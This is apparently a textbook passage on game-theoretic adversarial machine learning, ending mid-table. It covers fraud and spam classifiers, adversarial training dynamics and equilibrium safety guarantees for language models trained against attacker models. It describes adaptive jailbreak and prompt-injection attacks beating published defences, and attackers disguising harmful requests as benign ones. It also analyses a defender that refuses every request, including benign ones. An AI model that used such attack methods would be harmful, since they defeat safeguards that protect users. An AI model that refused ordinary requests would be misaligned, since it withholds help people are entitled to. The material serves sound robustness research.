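### Attackers hidden among ordinary users

So far, the defender has known what type of attacker it faces. A Bayesian game removes this assumption by giving a player several possible types, each with a known probability. In a Bayesian Nash equilibrium, each type of attacker best-responds to the defender's strategy, and the defender maximizes its expected payoff across the attacker types, given their strategies.

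In *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of Adversarial Classification*, Dritsoula, Loiseau and Musacchio (2016) study a simple case in which the defender faces an attacker with probability p and otherwise an ordinary user whose behaviour follows a fixed distribution. Because the ordinary user does not act strategically, they can include p in the defender's payoff and solve the game as a standard simultaneous one.

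An attacker who chooses behaviour v gets a reward R(v) and loses c_d if the defender flags it. The defender loses whatever the attacker gains, plus a penalty for every ordinary user it flags. The attacker keeps its reward even when caught. This assumption fits malicious apps that earn money before they are removed but, according to the paper, not spam filtering, because a blocked email earns nothing.

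Suppose a fifth of accounts belong to attackers, c_d is 4 and a false alarm costs 2. There are three levels of activity, with this equilibrium:

| Reward to an attacker | Share of ordinary users | Share of attackers | Chance of a flag |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 20% | 0% |
| 2 | 30% | 60% | 25% |
| 3 | 10% | 20% | 50% |

Every level is worth 1 to an attacker after the expected penalty for detection, so attackers have no reason to switch levels. At the top two levels, the defender's gain from catching attackers exactly equals its loss from false alarms, so it does equally well whether or not it flags. At the lowest level, the loss from false alarms would be greater than the gain from detections.

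The defender can produce these probabilities with threshold classifiers, which flag every account whose behaviour would earn an attacker at least some amount t. In the example, it sets t to 2 a quarter of the time and to 3 a quarter of the time, and otherwise flags nobody. Dritsoula and colleagues prove that the defender does no worse by using only threshold classifiers. This works because payoffs depend only on how likely the defender is to flag each behaviour. In equilibrium, that likelihood never falls as the attacker's reward rises, as long as ordinary users sometimes show every behaviour. Choosing the threshold at random can produce any set of probabilities that follows this rule. With 20 possible behaviours, the defender needs to consider only 21 classifiers instead of more than a million.

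They also show that attackers imitate ordinary users wherever detection is possible but not certain. In the table, attackers choose the middle level three times as often as the top one, just as ordinary users do.

### Unknown payoffs

*Scalable Optimal Classifiers for Adversarial Settings under Uncertainty* (Roussillon and Loiseau, 2021) extends the model to several types of attacker with different payoffs. The payoffs from detected and undetected attacks can be unrelated, so the game also covers spam. The defender chooses a limit on each type's expected payoff, then flags each behaviour just often enough to enforce all the limits. Finding an equilibrium strategy therefore means choosing one number per type, however many behaviours there are.

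They apply this to a set of 284,807 card transactions, assuming that a fraudster gains the amount of the transaction if undetected and nothing otherwise. If the limit is G euros, the bank flags a transaction of A euros with probability

max(0, 1 − G/A)

so it never flags a transaction of G euros or less. The best G depends on the cost of blocking a legitimate payment. When they set this cost at 0.6% of the amount, the bank flags about 90% of 700-euro transactions, which implies a limit of about 70 euros. At 7.4%, it flags only about 10% of them.

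The defender can learn the limits from labelled data, so it doesn't need to know in advance how common each type is or how ordinary users behave. The probability of finding an exactly optimal strategy approaches 1 exponentially as the sample grows, although the rate can be very slow. The defender still has to know what each type would gain from each behaviour, so learning from data removes only part of the uncertainty about payoffs.

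### Unknown strategies

A player may also be wrong about the other side's options. Dritsoula and colleagues simulate a defender who looks for intruders by counting visits to a valuable server, and who can add a second feature, the share of failed connections. The defender's payoff rises while attackers don't know about the new feature, then falls when they find out and adapt. In the equilibrium where both sides know about it, the defender loses much of the gain but still does better than with one feature. A defender considering a new sensor should therefore also assess how well it will work once attackers know about it.

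The defender can make the same mistake about the attacker. In the transparency study, for example, a stronger stand-in model raised the equilibrium error. Worst-case guarantees don't prevent this mistake, because they cover only the attacks included in the game model.

### Attackers who may not be rational

Within that set of attacks, a defender in a zero-sum game doesn't need to assume the attacker is rational. The defender's equilibrium strategy minimises the highest possible risk, so an attacker who chooses badly can't do more damage than one who chooses well.

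This also applies to the games of Dritsoula and colleagues and of Roussillon and Loiseau, although the payoffs are not exactly opposed. The attacker's choice doesn't affect the cost of false alarms, so adding that cost to the attacker's payoff makes the game zero-sum without changing anyone's best responses. In the example with three levels of activity, the defender loses an average of 0.4 per account, half from attacks and half from false alarms, whichever levels the attackers choose.

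The defender could do better against a predictable attacker. If all attackers ran a script that always used the top level, the defender could flag that level every time and nothing else. It would then gain 0.04 per account instead of losing 0.4. But if the attackers noticed and moved to the middle level, the defender would lose 0.56 per account.

A defender in a general-sum game is in a weaker position, because its equilibrium strategy may work only if the attacker responds as predicted. In the poisoning game, committing to defend just over 75% of the time gives the defender a loss of 0.075, because a rational attacker stays away. If the attacker attacks anyway, the loss rises to about 0.375. A rational attacker will also attack if its cost is 0.2 instead of the assumed 0.3, because it then gains about 0.1 after that cost, and the defender's loss rises by the same amount as before.

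The defender can still protect itself by always defending, which means a loss of 0.1 if no attack comes and 0.3 if one does. Always defending is better if the defender thinks there is more than about a 25% chance that the attacker will attack regardless.

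## Finding an equilibrium and measuring the distance to it

Even when an equilibrium is known to exist, the players still need a way to reach it. The most obvious method is for each side in turn to choose a best response to the other's latest strategy. Adversarial training roughly follows this method, alternating between attacking the current model and updating the model on the attacked data. Balcan and colleagues analyse the version in which both steps are exact best responses.

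### Alternating best responses

Take the earlier example from their linear game, in which a feature averages 0.01 in class 1 and −0.01 in class −1 and the attacker can shift it by up to 0.02. If this is the only feature, its weight always takes the sign of the class 1 average after the attack. A classifier trained on unaltered data has a positive weight, and the first three rounds then go like this:

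| Round | Weight the attacker faces | Shift in class 1 | Average in class 1 after the attack | Defender's new weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Positive | −0.02 | −0.01 | Negative |
| 2 | Negative | +0.02 | 0.03 | Positive |
| 3 | Positive | −0.02 | −0.01 | Negative |

In the second round, the attack leaves the average three times as far from zero as in the unaltered data, which makes the feature look more useful to the defender than it is. The third round repeats the first.

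With many features, the weight on each non-robust feature either changes sign or drops to zero every round. A weight that changes sign changes by at least its previous magnitude, so the classifier can converge only if all these weights shrink towards zero. The non-convergence theorem of Balcan and colleagues describes data for which the weights do not shrink this way.

### The experiments with linear classifiers

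Balcan and colleagues compared alternating training with the direct method, which minimises the loss under the best attack. On the data with 2,000 weak features, alternating training produced a classifier that was right 100% of the time on unaltered data and 0% of the time under attack. The direct method was right 70% of the time in both cases. The accuracies under attack don't depend on the quality of any particular attack, because the distance from a point to a linear boundary can be calculated exactly.

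If both sides had played exact best responses, the classifier would have relied on weights of the wrong sign every other round and failed on unaltered data too. The experiment used gradient updates instead, and the positive weights ended up larger than the negative ones. This fits the cycle in the table, where the average is 0.03 in one round and only −0.01 in the next.

The same comparison on images of handwritten zeros and ones used 8,000 training images and a budget of 64/255 per pixel. After ten rounds, the direct method classified about 80% of attacked images correctly and alternating training about 20%. The weights also changed almost three times as much per round under alternating training. With a budget of 96/255, the direct method still had a robust accuracy of about 50%, while alternating training had 0%. At 128/255, both had 0%.

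In these tests, the defender took five gradient steps per round. With only one step, the two methods had similar robust accuracy. A second step lowered the accuracy of alternating training by about 10 percentage points, and a third brought the total drop to almost 20. Extra steps slightly helped the direct method.

Balcan and colleagues call the result for one step surprising, but it has a simple explanation. When the attack has just been computed against the current weights, the slope of the loss on the attacked data equals the slope of the worst-case loss, so one step moves the weights in the same direction under either method. The methods differ only from the second step on, when alternating training keeps fitting an attack aimed at weights that have since changed. A defender who responds less fully to each attack can therefore end up with a better classifier.

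### A steady score is not an equilibrium

Researchers who adversarially train neural networks typically attack a small batch of images, update the network and move on to a new batch. This is closer to taking one step per round than to computing exact best responses, and it can look stable. Wang, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Balance, Imbalance, and Rebalance*, trained networks on CIFAR-10 against PGD attacks. Accuracy under attack levelled off and stayed roughly constant for as long as they kept the same learning rate, which sets the size of each update.

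Cutting the learning rate raised accuracy under attack on the training images but sharply lowered it on the test images. This happened at whatever point in training the cut was made, and bigger cuts caused bigger falls. The proposed explanation is that smaller updates let the network memorise attacked training images. One comparison used a saved set of attacked images that the network had misclassified at epoch 60 (an epoch is one pass through the training data). Without a cut, the network got fewer than 25% of them right from epoch 150 onwards. With a cut, it got most of them right.

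Memorising these images can make a network easier to attack. Suppose an attack adds dog-like patterns, too faint for people to notice, to a picture of a cat. A network that memorises the altered picture as a cat learns to associate those patterns with cats, which makes it easier for an attack to get the network to mistake real dogs for cats. The test results support this account. If the network had often mistaken one class for another on training images before the cut, it more often made the reverse mistake on test images afterwards.

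The attacker and defender had not reached a Nash equilibrium on the training images when the score was steady before the learning rate was cut, because the defender could still reduce its loss by taking smaller steps. The defender's gain on the training images did not carry over to new images. Wang and colleagues largely prevented the later fall in the score by cutting the learning rate less, strengthening the attack during training and limiting how closely the network could fit the attacked images.

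### The gain from deviating

A better test of whether a pair of strategies is an equilibrium is to calculate how much each player could gain by changing only its own strategy. In a zero-sum game, these gains are the two differences that can be at most γ in an approximate equilibrium. The larger gain is the distance from equilibrium, which is zero exactly when the pair is an equilibrium. In a general-sum game, each player's gain is measured in its own payoff.

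In the game with a word filter and a link filter, suppose each side chooses between its two options with equal probability. The risk is then 0.3, which is also the value of the game. But the spammer could raise the risk to 0.35 by always disguising words, while the defender can't lower it, so the distance to equilibrium is 0.05. The defender is using the wrong mixture, which we couldn't have learned from the risk alone.

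Theorists often add the two gains together and call the sum the duality gap of the pair. This differs from the duality gap of a game, which compares the two orders of play. If the game has a value v, the sum can be written as

[ max over φ′ of R(h, φ′) − v ] + [ v − min over h′ of R(h′, φ) ]

The first bracket is the amount by which the classifier's worst-case risk exceeds the lowest achievable, and the second is how far the attack falls short of an optimal one. A pair can therefore be far from equilibrium even if the classifier is optimal, because the attack may be weak.

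This happens in the linear game when the defender minimises the worst-case loss directly. The resulting classifier gives the weak features no weight, so the formula for the best attack leaves them unaltered. The defender would then gain against that attack by using them again. The classifier and the attack are therefore not an equilibrium, even though the same classifier appears in every equilibrium. A defender who only wants a robust classifier needs to consider only the first bracket.

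### Averaging past play

One way to stop the cycle is to respond to everything the other player has done so far instead of only its latest move. In fictitious play, which George Brown introduced in 1951, each player chooses a best response to the mixture of the opponent's past choices. The same year, Julia Robinson proved that the averages of both players' choices approach the set of equilibria in finite zero-sum games.

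The players' choices need not settle down. *Tie-breaking Agnostic Lower Bound for Fictitious Play* (Wang, 2025) works out the sequence for rock-paper-scissors. If both players start with rock and break ties in a fixed order, they play rock once, paper three times, scissors five times, rock seven times and so on. The runs keep getting longer, but the shares of the three moves approach one third each. If a win is worth 1 and a loss −1, a player could gain 0.222 per round after 9 rounds by switching to the best reply to the opponent's average mix of moves, but only 0.022 after 900 rounds.

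In the one-feature cycle, the defender can stay close to the equilibrium by retraining each round on all the attacked data so far, while the attacker responds to the defender's latest classifier. The attacks in the first four rounds give class 1 averages of −0.01, 0.03, −0.01 and −0.01. These add up to zero, so after the fourth round the defender gives the feature no weight, as in equilibrium. Later attacks change the overall average less and less, so the weight stays close to zero.

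Averaging the results after running the original cycle would not help. The attacker pushes the feature down in half the rounds and up in the other half, so the combined data have an average of 0.01 and the defender would still use the feature. The average has to influence the players' choices during training.

Fictitious play can also be very slow. In the rock-paper-scissors example, the possible gain after t rounds falls in proportion to 1/√t. Samuel Karlin conjectured in 1959 that this rate holds for every finite zero-sum game. Wang disproved the conjecture with a game in which each player has ten choices, there are no ties between best responses after the first move, and the gain falls only as fast as 1/t^(1/3).

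Abernethy, Lazarsfeld and Wibisono (2026) then showed in *Arbitrarily Slow Polynomial Convergence of Fictitious Play* that for every whole number k ≥ 2, there is a game in which fictitious play converges at a rate of 1/t^(1/k), where t is the number of rounds. In their game with 76 choices per player, the rate is 1/t^(1/8), so getting ten times closer to equilibrium eventually takes about 100 million times as many rounds. In general-sum games, such as the spam game, fictitious play may never converge.

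Other averaging methods change each player's strategy gradually. They limit a player's regret, which is the difference between its average result and the result of the best single strategy in hindsight. Suppose that after T rounds, the attacker's regret is at most r_A and the defender's at most r_D. Write h̄ for the mixture that draws one of the T past classifiers at random, and φ̄ for the same mixture of past attacks. Then

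max over φ of R(h̄, φ) ≤ average risk over the T rounds + r_A

min over h of R(h, φ̄) ≥ average risk over the T rounds − r_D

Subtracting the second line from the first shows that the two gains from deviating add up to at most r_A + r_D. If both regrets shrink to zero, the averaged strategies approach equilibrium, although the current strategies may still cycle.

The guarantee applies to the mixture, so the defender has to store many classifiers and draw one for each input. If the classifiers are linear and the loss is convex, the defender can average their weights instead, because the averaged classifier's loss is never higher than the average of the individual losses. Averaging the weights of neural networks gives no such guarantee.

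### Solving a game over a list

If each side has only a short list of strategies, the defender can measure the outcome of every combination and compute an exact equilibrium from the resulting table. Rathbun, Mahmood and colleagues did this for image classifiers in *Game Theoretic Mixed Experts for Combinational Adversarial Machine Learning* (2022). On CIFAR-10 they used seven defences, including adversarially trained networks and networks that apply random transformations to each image. The defender could choose a single defence or a small group that votes. The attacker knew every model on the list but not which ones the defender would draw.

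They filled the table with each defence's accuracy under each attack and used linear programming to find both sides' probabilities. Mixing looked promising because, on average, only about 22% of images altered to fool one defence also fooled another.

The table shows the lowest accuracy under any attack in the study:

| Defender's strategy | CIFAR-10 | Tiny ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Best single defence | 45% | 11% |
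| Mixture | 63% | 24.5% |
| Mixture with detection | 82.31% | 57.40% |

A defender with detection can label an image as adversarial when the vote has no clear winner, which counts as a success if the image has been altered. The defender could exploit this rule by flagging every image, just as a language model can play the jailbreak game perfectly by refusing every request. Rathbun and colleagues therefore gave the attacker the option of leaving the image unaltered. Detection still reduced accuracy on unaltered CIFAR-10 images from 96.2% to 82.9%.

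The solution is an equilibrium only among the attacks and defenses on the list. One adversarially trained network was 52% accurate under the strongest of three attacks on single models, but 45% accurate under the strongest attack in the whole study. For the mixtures with detection, Rathbun and colleagues designed a special attack that was 50% more successful on CIFAR-10 than their general attack on several models. Without this special attack, the study would have made the detectors look much better than they were.

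The attacks on several models also combine the models' gradients. Dbouk and Shanbhag showed that following an average gradient can miss changes that searching one model at a time would find, so the 63% figure may be too optimistic.

A defender can improve the list by solving the game, searching for a better reply to each side's mixture, adding any it finds, and solving again. If both searches were exact and neither found an improvement, the solution would be an equilibrium of the full game. But nobody knows how to make these searches exact for neural networks.

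### Why there is no general method

Two kinds of zero-sum game are easy to solve. Linear programming solves finite games whose payoff tables are small enough to write down, and efficient methods exist for games whose loss is convex in the defender's choice and concave in the attacker's. A neural network's loss is generally neither convex in the weights nor concave in the input.

Instead of an equilibrium, researchers often look for a stationary point, where neither player can improve its result at more than a negligible rate by moving a tiny distance. This is a much weaker condition than equilibrium. Suppose the defender picks x and the attacker picks y, both between −1 and 1, and the loss is y² − x². The point (0, 0) is stationary because the slopes in x and y are both zero there. But 0 is the worst possible choice for each player. The defender could lower the loss by 1 by moving to x =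 1, and the attacker could raise it by 1 by moving to y = 1.

Even stationary points are hard to find in general. *The Complexity of Min-Max Optimization with Product Constraints* (Bernasconi and Castiglioni, February 2026) proved that finding an approximate one is PPAD-hard. PPAD is the class of search problems no harder than taking an exponentially large network of separate paths and loops, starting with one end of a path, and finding another end. Another end always exists, but following the path to it may take exponentially many steps. Finding a Nash equilibrium of a two-player general-sum game is one of the hardest problems in this class.

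A 2021 result had established PPAD-hardness for problems in which one player's choice can limit the other's options. The new proof covers players whose options are independent, as in the usual evasion game, where the attacker has the same perturbation budget whatever weights the defender picks.

For ordinary minimisation, gradient descent finds an approximate stationary point in a number of steps proportional to 1/ε², where ε is the permitted error. Each step can lower the loss, so the search can't cycle. With two opposing players, one player's progress can undo the other's, and in general no single quantity improves at every step.

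PPAD-hardness rules out a fast general method only if some problems in PPAD have no fast algorithm. Nobody has proved this, and a proof would also show that P differs from NP, which is itself unproven. *Min-Max Optimization Requires Exponentially Many Queries* (Bernasconi, Castiglioni and colleagues, 2026) proves a limit that doesn't depend on this assumption. If a method learns about the loss only by querying its value and slope at chosen points, the number of queries it needs in the worst case grows exponentially with the number of variables, even with unlimited computation between queries.

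Two papers in June 2026 showed that min-max optimisation can be hard even when the loss is simple. Bernasconi, Castiglioni and colleagues (2026), in *The Complexity of Min-Max Optimization for Quadratic Polynomials*, proved PPAD-hardness for quadratic losses in which each variable appears in at most three terms. Anagnostides, Panageas and colleagues (2026), in *The Computational Complexity of Team Zero-Sum Games*, independently proved hardness for quadratic losses. They also showed that finding an approximate Nash equilibrium is PPAD-hard when two teams of two players compete. The members of a team share a payoff but randomise independently, like two spammers with the same goal who cannot communicate. If each team could coordinate as a single player, linear programming would solve the game.

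The most recent result concerns games in which each player controls one number. *CLS Hardness of 2D Min-Max Optimization with Product Constraints* (Kalavasis, Patsilinakos and colleagues, 2026) proved in October that any deterministic method may need a number of queries proportional to 1/√ε, where ε is the permitted error, so making ε 100 times smaller can take at least ten times as many queries. It also proved that the problem is CLS-hard when the method can inspect the program that computes the loss. CLS is a smaller class within PPAD, so this is weaker evidence of difficulty than PPAD-hardness. With so few variables, a simple grid search would still find a rough answer quickly, but a very precise one is probably out of reach in the worst case.

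These are all worst-case results. The proofs use specially constructed losses, some of which encode logic circuits, and the losses that arise in adversarial training may be much easier. The linear game is easier, for example, because the formula for the best attack turns it into an ordinary minimisation problem. Still, the results mean that a general guarantee for adversarial training would have to rely on some special property of the data or the model.

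### Weak attacks make the distance look smaller

To calculate the attacker's gain exactly, an evaluator needs a best response to the classifier. In practice, the evaluator tries an attack that may be weaker, so the measured gain is a lower bound on the true gain. The defender's measured gain is also a lower bound, because training may not find the best classifier against a given attack. A small measured distance can therefore mean either that the pair is close to equilibrium or that the evaluator didn't search well enough.

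Robey and colleagues trained a network on FGSM attacks. An evaluator who tested it with FGSM alone would conclude that the attacker had nothing to gain by changing its attack, but switching to PGD raised the error by 92.5 percentage points.

An adaptive attack is designed for the defence under test, so it comes closer to a best response than a fixed set of altered inputs does. But an adaptive attack can still be weak. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020), Tramer, Carlini and colleagues got around 13 published defences whose developers had already tried to evaluate them with adaptive attacks.

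Language models have the same problem. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) re-evaluated 12 recent defences against jailbreaks and against prompt injections, which aim to make a model take harmful actions. Most of the original evaluations had reported attack success rates near zero. Attacks adapted to each defence succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the 12.

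For many of these defences, the original tests therefore missed most of what an attacker could gain. Part of the increase may reflect a more powerful attacker as well as a better search, since Nasr and colleagues assume an attacker who uses considerable resources. If the original developers assumed a less persistent attacker, the two success rates come from games that allow the attacker different strategies, so an evaluation should state how many attempts and how much computation the attacker may use.

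## Equilibrium guarantees for language models trained against an attacker

Developers can also train a language model alongside a second model that learns to write attacks against it, so that each adapts to the other. *GPT-Red* (2026), for example, describes an attacker trained alongside varied defending models. Two other papers prove that the defender would be safe if this kind of training reached an equilibrium.

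### One model asks, another answers and a judge scores

In the zero-sum game of Liu and colleagues, a reward model scores the defender's answer to each of the attacker's prompts. An unsafe answer gets −1 and a safe one gets from 0 to 1. V(A, D) is the average score when attacker A plays against defender D.

The training method, Self-RedTeam, uses one network as both attacker and defender, with different instructions for each role. In both roles, the network generates private reasoning before it writes. The attacker receives a plain request to rewrite. Half of the requests are harmful, such as one for a program that deletes government files. The rest only resemble harmful requests, such as one for a program that reads public government files. The attacker tries to disguise the harmful requests and make the benign ones look suspicious.

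### Two deviations prove the theorem

At a Nash equilibrium (A*, D*) of this game, the judge rates the defender's answer to every prompt as safe, even if the attacker never sends that prompt. The theorem's main assumption is that a refusal scores 0 on any prompt, because it is safe but unhelpful.

To prove this, suppose D* gives an unsafe answer to some prompt p. The attacker could send p every time and bring the average score down to −1. Since A* is a best response to D*, it must do at least as well, so V(A*, D*) is also −1. But the defender could score 0 against A* by refusing every prompt. The defender would gain by switching, so the pair is not an equilibrium.

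Liu and colleagues point out that the theorem doesn't guarantee that training will reach an equilibrium. In practice, they also reward both players for using the right format, and reward the attacker for keeping harmful requests harmful and benign ones benign. These extra rewards are not zero-sum. The paper treats them as soft versions of constraints on the allowed strategies, including the constraint that the defender must not refuse benign prompts.

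According to the paper, the theorem applies "verbatim" to the constrained game, but the proof needs a small correction. A defender that is not allowed to refuse benign prompts cannot refuse everything, so the proof can no longer use the second deviation. It can instead use a defender that refuses harmful prompts and answers benign ones safely, provided that this defender can tell the two apart.

### A defender that refuses everything

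The following two-prompt game is not in the paper. The attacker sends either a harmful prompt or a benign one, and the defender refuses or answers. These are the scores:

| Prompt | Defender refuses | Defender answers |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 0 | −1 |
| Benign | 0 | +1 |

Suppose the attacker always sends the harmful prompt and the defender refuses everything. The attacker can't lower the score by sending the benign prompt, because the defender would refuse that too. The defender can't raise the score either, since answering the harmful prompt would lower it and the attacker never sends the benign one. The pair is therefore an equilibrium and satisfies the theorem, even though a defender that refuses everything is useless.

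A defender that refuses the harmful prompt and answers the benign one is also in equilibrium with this attacker. The score is 0 in both cases, so the developers can't tell from it which defender they have trained.

Now suppose that refusing the benign prompt scores −1. The attacker gains by sending the benign prompt to a defender that refuses everything, so that pair is no longer an equilibrium. But an equilibrium can still include some needless refusals. A defender that answers the benign prompt 60% of the time averages 0.2 on it, so the attacker still prefers the harmful prompt, which scores 0. Any defender that answers the benign prompt at least half the time can be part of an equilibrium.

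The rewards in Self-RedTeam close this gap. The defender gains or loses one amount according to whether its answer is harmful, and another according to whether it correctly chose to refuse or comply. If these amounts are 1 and 0.5, the scores become:

| Prompt | Defender refuses | Defender answers |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 1.5 | −1.5 |
| Benign | 0.5 | 1.5 |

The defender can now guarantee the maximum of 1.5 by responding correctly to both prompts. If it ever makes a mistake on one of them, the attacker can push the average below 1.5 by sending that prompt. Every equilibrium defender therefore refuses the harmful prompt and answers the benign one every time.

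As a similar precaution, *Learning to Attack and Defend* (2026) rewards the defender for resisting attacks on adversarial prompts and for being helpful on benign ones, to prevent it from refusing everything.

### Unsafe answers to prompts that nobody sends

Suppose that the benign prompt in the first table of scores, a question about storing household chemicals, also has an unsafe answer that scores −1. The attacker always sends the harmful prompt, which the defender refuses. On the benign prompt, the defender chooses the good answer or the unsafe one with equal probability, for an average score of 0.

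This is an equilibrium as well. The attacker gains nothing by switching to a prompt that also averages 0, and the defender gains nothing by improving its answer to a prompt the attacker never sends. But anyone who asked about household chemicals would get an unsafe answer half the time.

The proof does not cover this case because it assumes a single fixed answer to each prompt. When the defender draws its answers at random, as language models normally do, the two deviations show only that the average score on each prompt is at least 0. Since no answer scores above 1, as many as half the answers to a prompt can be unsafe.

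Wen, He and colleagues (2026), in *MAGIC*, point out that a guarantee about averages allows individual unsafe answers. They instead use subgame-perfect equilibrium, which Han and Zhu applied to multi-turn jailbreaks. A subgame is the part of a game that remains after some sequence of moves, and here each prompt starts one. A pair (A*, D*) is a subgame-perfect equilibrium if

D* gets the highest possible average score on every prompt

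A* gets the attacker's highest possible average payoff, given how D* answers

The first condition is stricter than the corresponding condition for a Nash equilibrium because it also covers prompts that A* never sends. In the two-prompt game, the defender must refuse the harmful prompt and always give the good answer to the benign one. This rules out both the defender that refuses everything and the one that tosses a coin, even if refusing a benign prompt carries no penalty.

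The theorem assumes that every prompt has a highest-scoring answer, and that this answer scores at least 0. Every answer that the defender gives with positive probability is then safe. The defender can average the highest score on a prompt by always giving a highest-scoring answer. If it sometimes gave a lower-scoring answer, its average would be lower, which the first equilibrium condition forbids. All its answers therefore get the highest score, and are safe because that score is at least 0.

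The proof never uses the second condition. A defender that gives only top-scoring answers to every prompt is safe whatever the attacker does, so the theorem is about an ideal defender. The attacker matters during training because it finds prompts on which the defender still gives lower-scoring answers.

A language model can satisfy the first condition only approximately. Unless developers restrict how it picks its words, it gives almost every possible text a positive probability, including unsafe text. Wen and colleagues also consider an exact subgame-perfect equilibrium intractable for language models. They approximate it by training one player at a time while the other is frozen, switching every 15 steps.

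The defender therefore trains only on prompts that its attacker writes, whereas the theorem requires it to do well on every possible prompt. It helps if the attacker uses a wide range of tactics. Liu and colleagues found that an attacker trained against a fixed defender used the same tactic in 86.3% of its attacks. When the defender trained too, no tactic accounted for more than 30%.

*DACE* (2026) describes how, in practice, attackers settle on a few kinds of successful attack while defenders forget how to resist earlier ones. Its method rewards the attacker for varied strategies and keeps a pool of old attacks for the defender to practise on, which is a little like fictitious play.

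### Payoffs that are not opposites

*Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games* introduces AdvGame, which trains the attacker and defender as separate networks. The paper argues that a model capable of writing harmful attacks is necessarily unsafe as a defender. Sharing one network also fits badly with the definition of Nash equilibrium, because any change to its weights can affect both players' strategies.

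AdvGame also rejects zero-sum payoffs. Its defender should comply with benign requests and deflect harmful ones by giving safe information on a related subject. If the attacker's payoff were the negative of the defender's, the attacker would succeed whenever it made the defender produce gibberish, because gibberish is neither a helpful answer nor a good deflection. The paper argues that this makes the attacker's task too easy, so training would not come close to the equilibrium and the defender would not become robust.

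The attacker in AdvGame is instead rewarded when the defender complies with a harmful request or deflects a benign one. It gains little from writing gibberish and has to make harmful requests look benign or benign ones look harmful. Another judge checks that each rewritten prompt keeps the meaning of the original request.

The argument against zero-sum payoffs is more about training than about the equilibrium. At an exact zero-sum equilibrium, the defender would not answer the attacker's prompts with gibberish, because a proper answer would score higher.

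### Does the best answer depend on the attacker?

Each player in AdvGame also pays a penalty for moving away from a reference model, which is normally the model it started from. If answer y to a prompt earns the defender a reward R(y), the best policy gives it a probability proportional to

π_ref(y) · exp(R(y)/β)

where π_ref(y) is its probability under the reference model and β sets the strength of the penalty. Only one policy fits this formula, and the uniqueness argument described earlier relies on that policy being the same whatever the attacker does.

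However, the reward also depends on the original request. The paper's appendix notes that the equilibrium policy depends on this request too, and that the trained defender sees only the rewritten prompt and has to infer whether the request was harmful. The uniqueness argument therefore applies to a defender with more information than the trained one has.

As an example that is not in the paper, suppose a thief wants to break into someone else's car, a driver has locked the keys inside their own, and the two requests are equally common. The attacker can turn both into the same prompt: "How do I open a locked car without the key?"

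Suppose the attacker uses this wording for 90% of the thieves' requests and 10% of the drivers'. Then 90% of the prompts with this wording come from thieves, and the defender should deflect. If the attacker reverses the percentages, 90% come from drivers, and the defender should answer. So whether the defender should answer this prompt depends on the attacker's strategy.

This breaks a step in the argument, but the game may still have only one equilibrium. Suppose the defender gets 1 for answering a driver or deflecting a thief and 0 otherwise, and the attacker gets the reverse. The more often the defender answers the shared prompt, the more often the attacker uses it for thieves rather than drivers, which makes answering less attractive to the defender. Only one rate of answering balances these effects, so this small game has a single equilibrium. If the reference models favour neither request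 and neither answer, that rate is 50%.

So the conclusion can hold even though the argument fails, but uniqueness in larger games where the defender sees only the prompt would need another proof. The example also shows that a defender at equilibrium may help half the thieves who use the shared prompt. A strict judge of faithfulness would make shared prompts rarer, but some ordinary questions fit both a harmful and a benign purpose.

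The two safety theorems avoid this problem by assuming that the score depends only on the prompt and the answer. Self-RedTeam's judge labels the rewritten prompt, which fits the assumption. Wen and colleagues, however, define a refusal reward that depends on whether the original request was safe, so their implemented game can have shared prompts to which no single answer is always right.

The penalty in AdvGame also means that the equilibrium cannot guarantee that every answer is safe, because an unsafe answer that the reference model sometimes gives keeps a positive probability. The size of that probability depends on the judge, which compares pairs of answers. In the paper's model, the reward difference between two answers is the logarithm of the odds that the judge prefers the first to the second.

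The experiments use β = 0.1, which raises those odds to the tenth power. Suppose the reference model gives a safe answer half the time and an unsafe one the other half. If the judge prefers the safe answer 60% of the time, the odds are 1.5, and 1.5¹⁰ is about 58, so the defender at equilibrium would still give the unsafe answer about 1.7% of the time. If the judge preferred the safe answer 90% of the time, the defender would almost never give the unsafe one.

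### A minimax game for safety classifiers

A developer can also put a separate classifier in front of a language model to flag harmful text. *Enhancing LLM Safety Through a Theoretical Minimax Game Lens* (Deng, Yang and colleagues, 2026) trains such a classifier, DuoGuard, against a generator that rewrites labelled examples. The classifier is trained to lower its cross-entropy, and the generator is trained to raise it, with a penalty, weighted by β, for moving away from the generator's reference model.

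The classifier sees only the rewritten text, and its best response takes this into account:

probability of "harmful" for a text = the share of that text's appearances that come from harmful examples

This share changes whenever the generator changes its strategy. For the question about the locked car, the classifier would give 90% or 10%, depending on which group of requests the generator mostly turned into that text. AdvGame's uniqueness argument does not account for this dependence.

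Deng and colleagues prove that their game has an equilibrium. They assume a finite number of texts and a classifier that gives every label at least some minimum probability γ. The payoff is then convex in the classifier's probabilities and concave in the generator's, so the minimax theorem applies. The proof assumes these probabilities can be set freely, which is not true of a neural network.

They also prove that alternating best responses converge to the equilibrium if β is large enough. Each time both players have responded, the distance to the equilibrium shrinks by at least a constant factor. The players don't cycle endlessly as they do in the linear game, because a large penalty makes the generator respond less strongly to changes in the classifier.

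The paper doesn't work out how large β has to be, but its proof implies that the threshold is roughly

4 / (αγ)

where α is the smallest probability with which any text appears. With 1,000 possible texts, α is at most 0.001. If γ is 0.01, β has to be above 400,000. The cross-entropy on a single text is at most 4.6 in this case, so such a penalty would stop the generator from changing the relative probability of any two rewrites by more than about 0.001%. The theorem therefore guarantees convergence only for an attacker that hardly adapts at all. Training may well converge with a much smaller penalty, but the theorem doesn't show it.

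The practical algorithm also differs from the one in the theorem. It keeps adding misclassified texts to the training data and retrains the classifier on the whole collection, so the classifier doesn't respond only to the latest generator.

The resulting classifier has half a billion parameters. Its F1 score, the same kind of measure as for the spam filters, averaged 74.9 out of 100 on six English benchmarks, compared with 63.4 for LlamaGuard3, which is 16 times larger. LlamaGuard3 did better on two of the six, XSTest and OpenAI Moderation. The benchmarks are fixed collections of text, so the scores don't show how DuoGuard would do against a new generator trained to fool it.

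### What the experiments found

Liu and colleagues trained five models with 3 to 14 billion parameters from the Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.1 families. Wen and colleagues trained three models from the same families, and *Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games* trained two. All three papers include Qwen2.5-7B. The table shows its results before and after training on disguised harmful prompts from two benchmarks, WildJailbreak and HarmBench, and on benign WildJailbreak prompts that look like attacks:

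| Method | Harmful answers, WildJailbreak | Harmful answers, HarmBench | Compliance with benign prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
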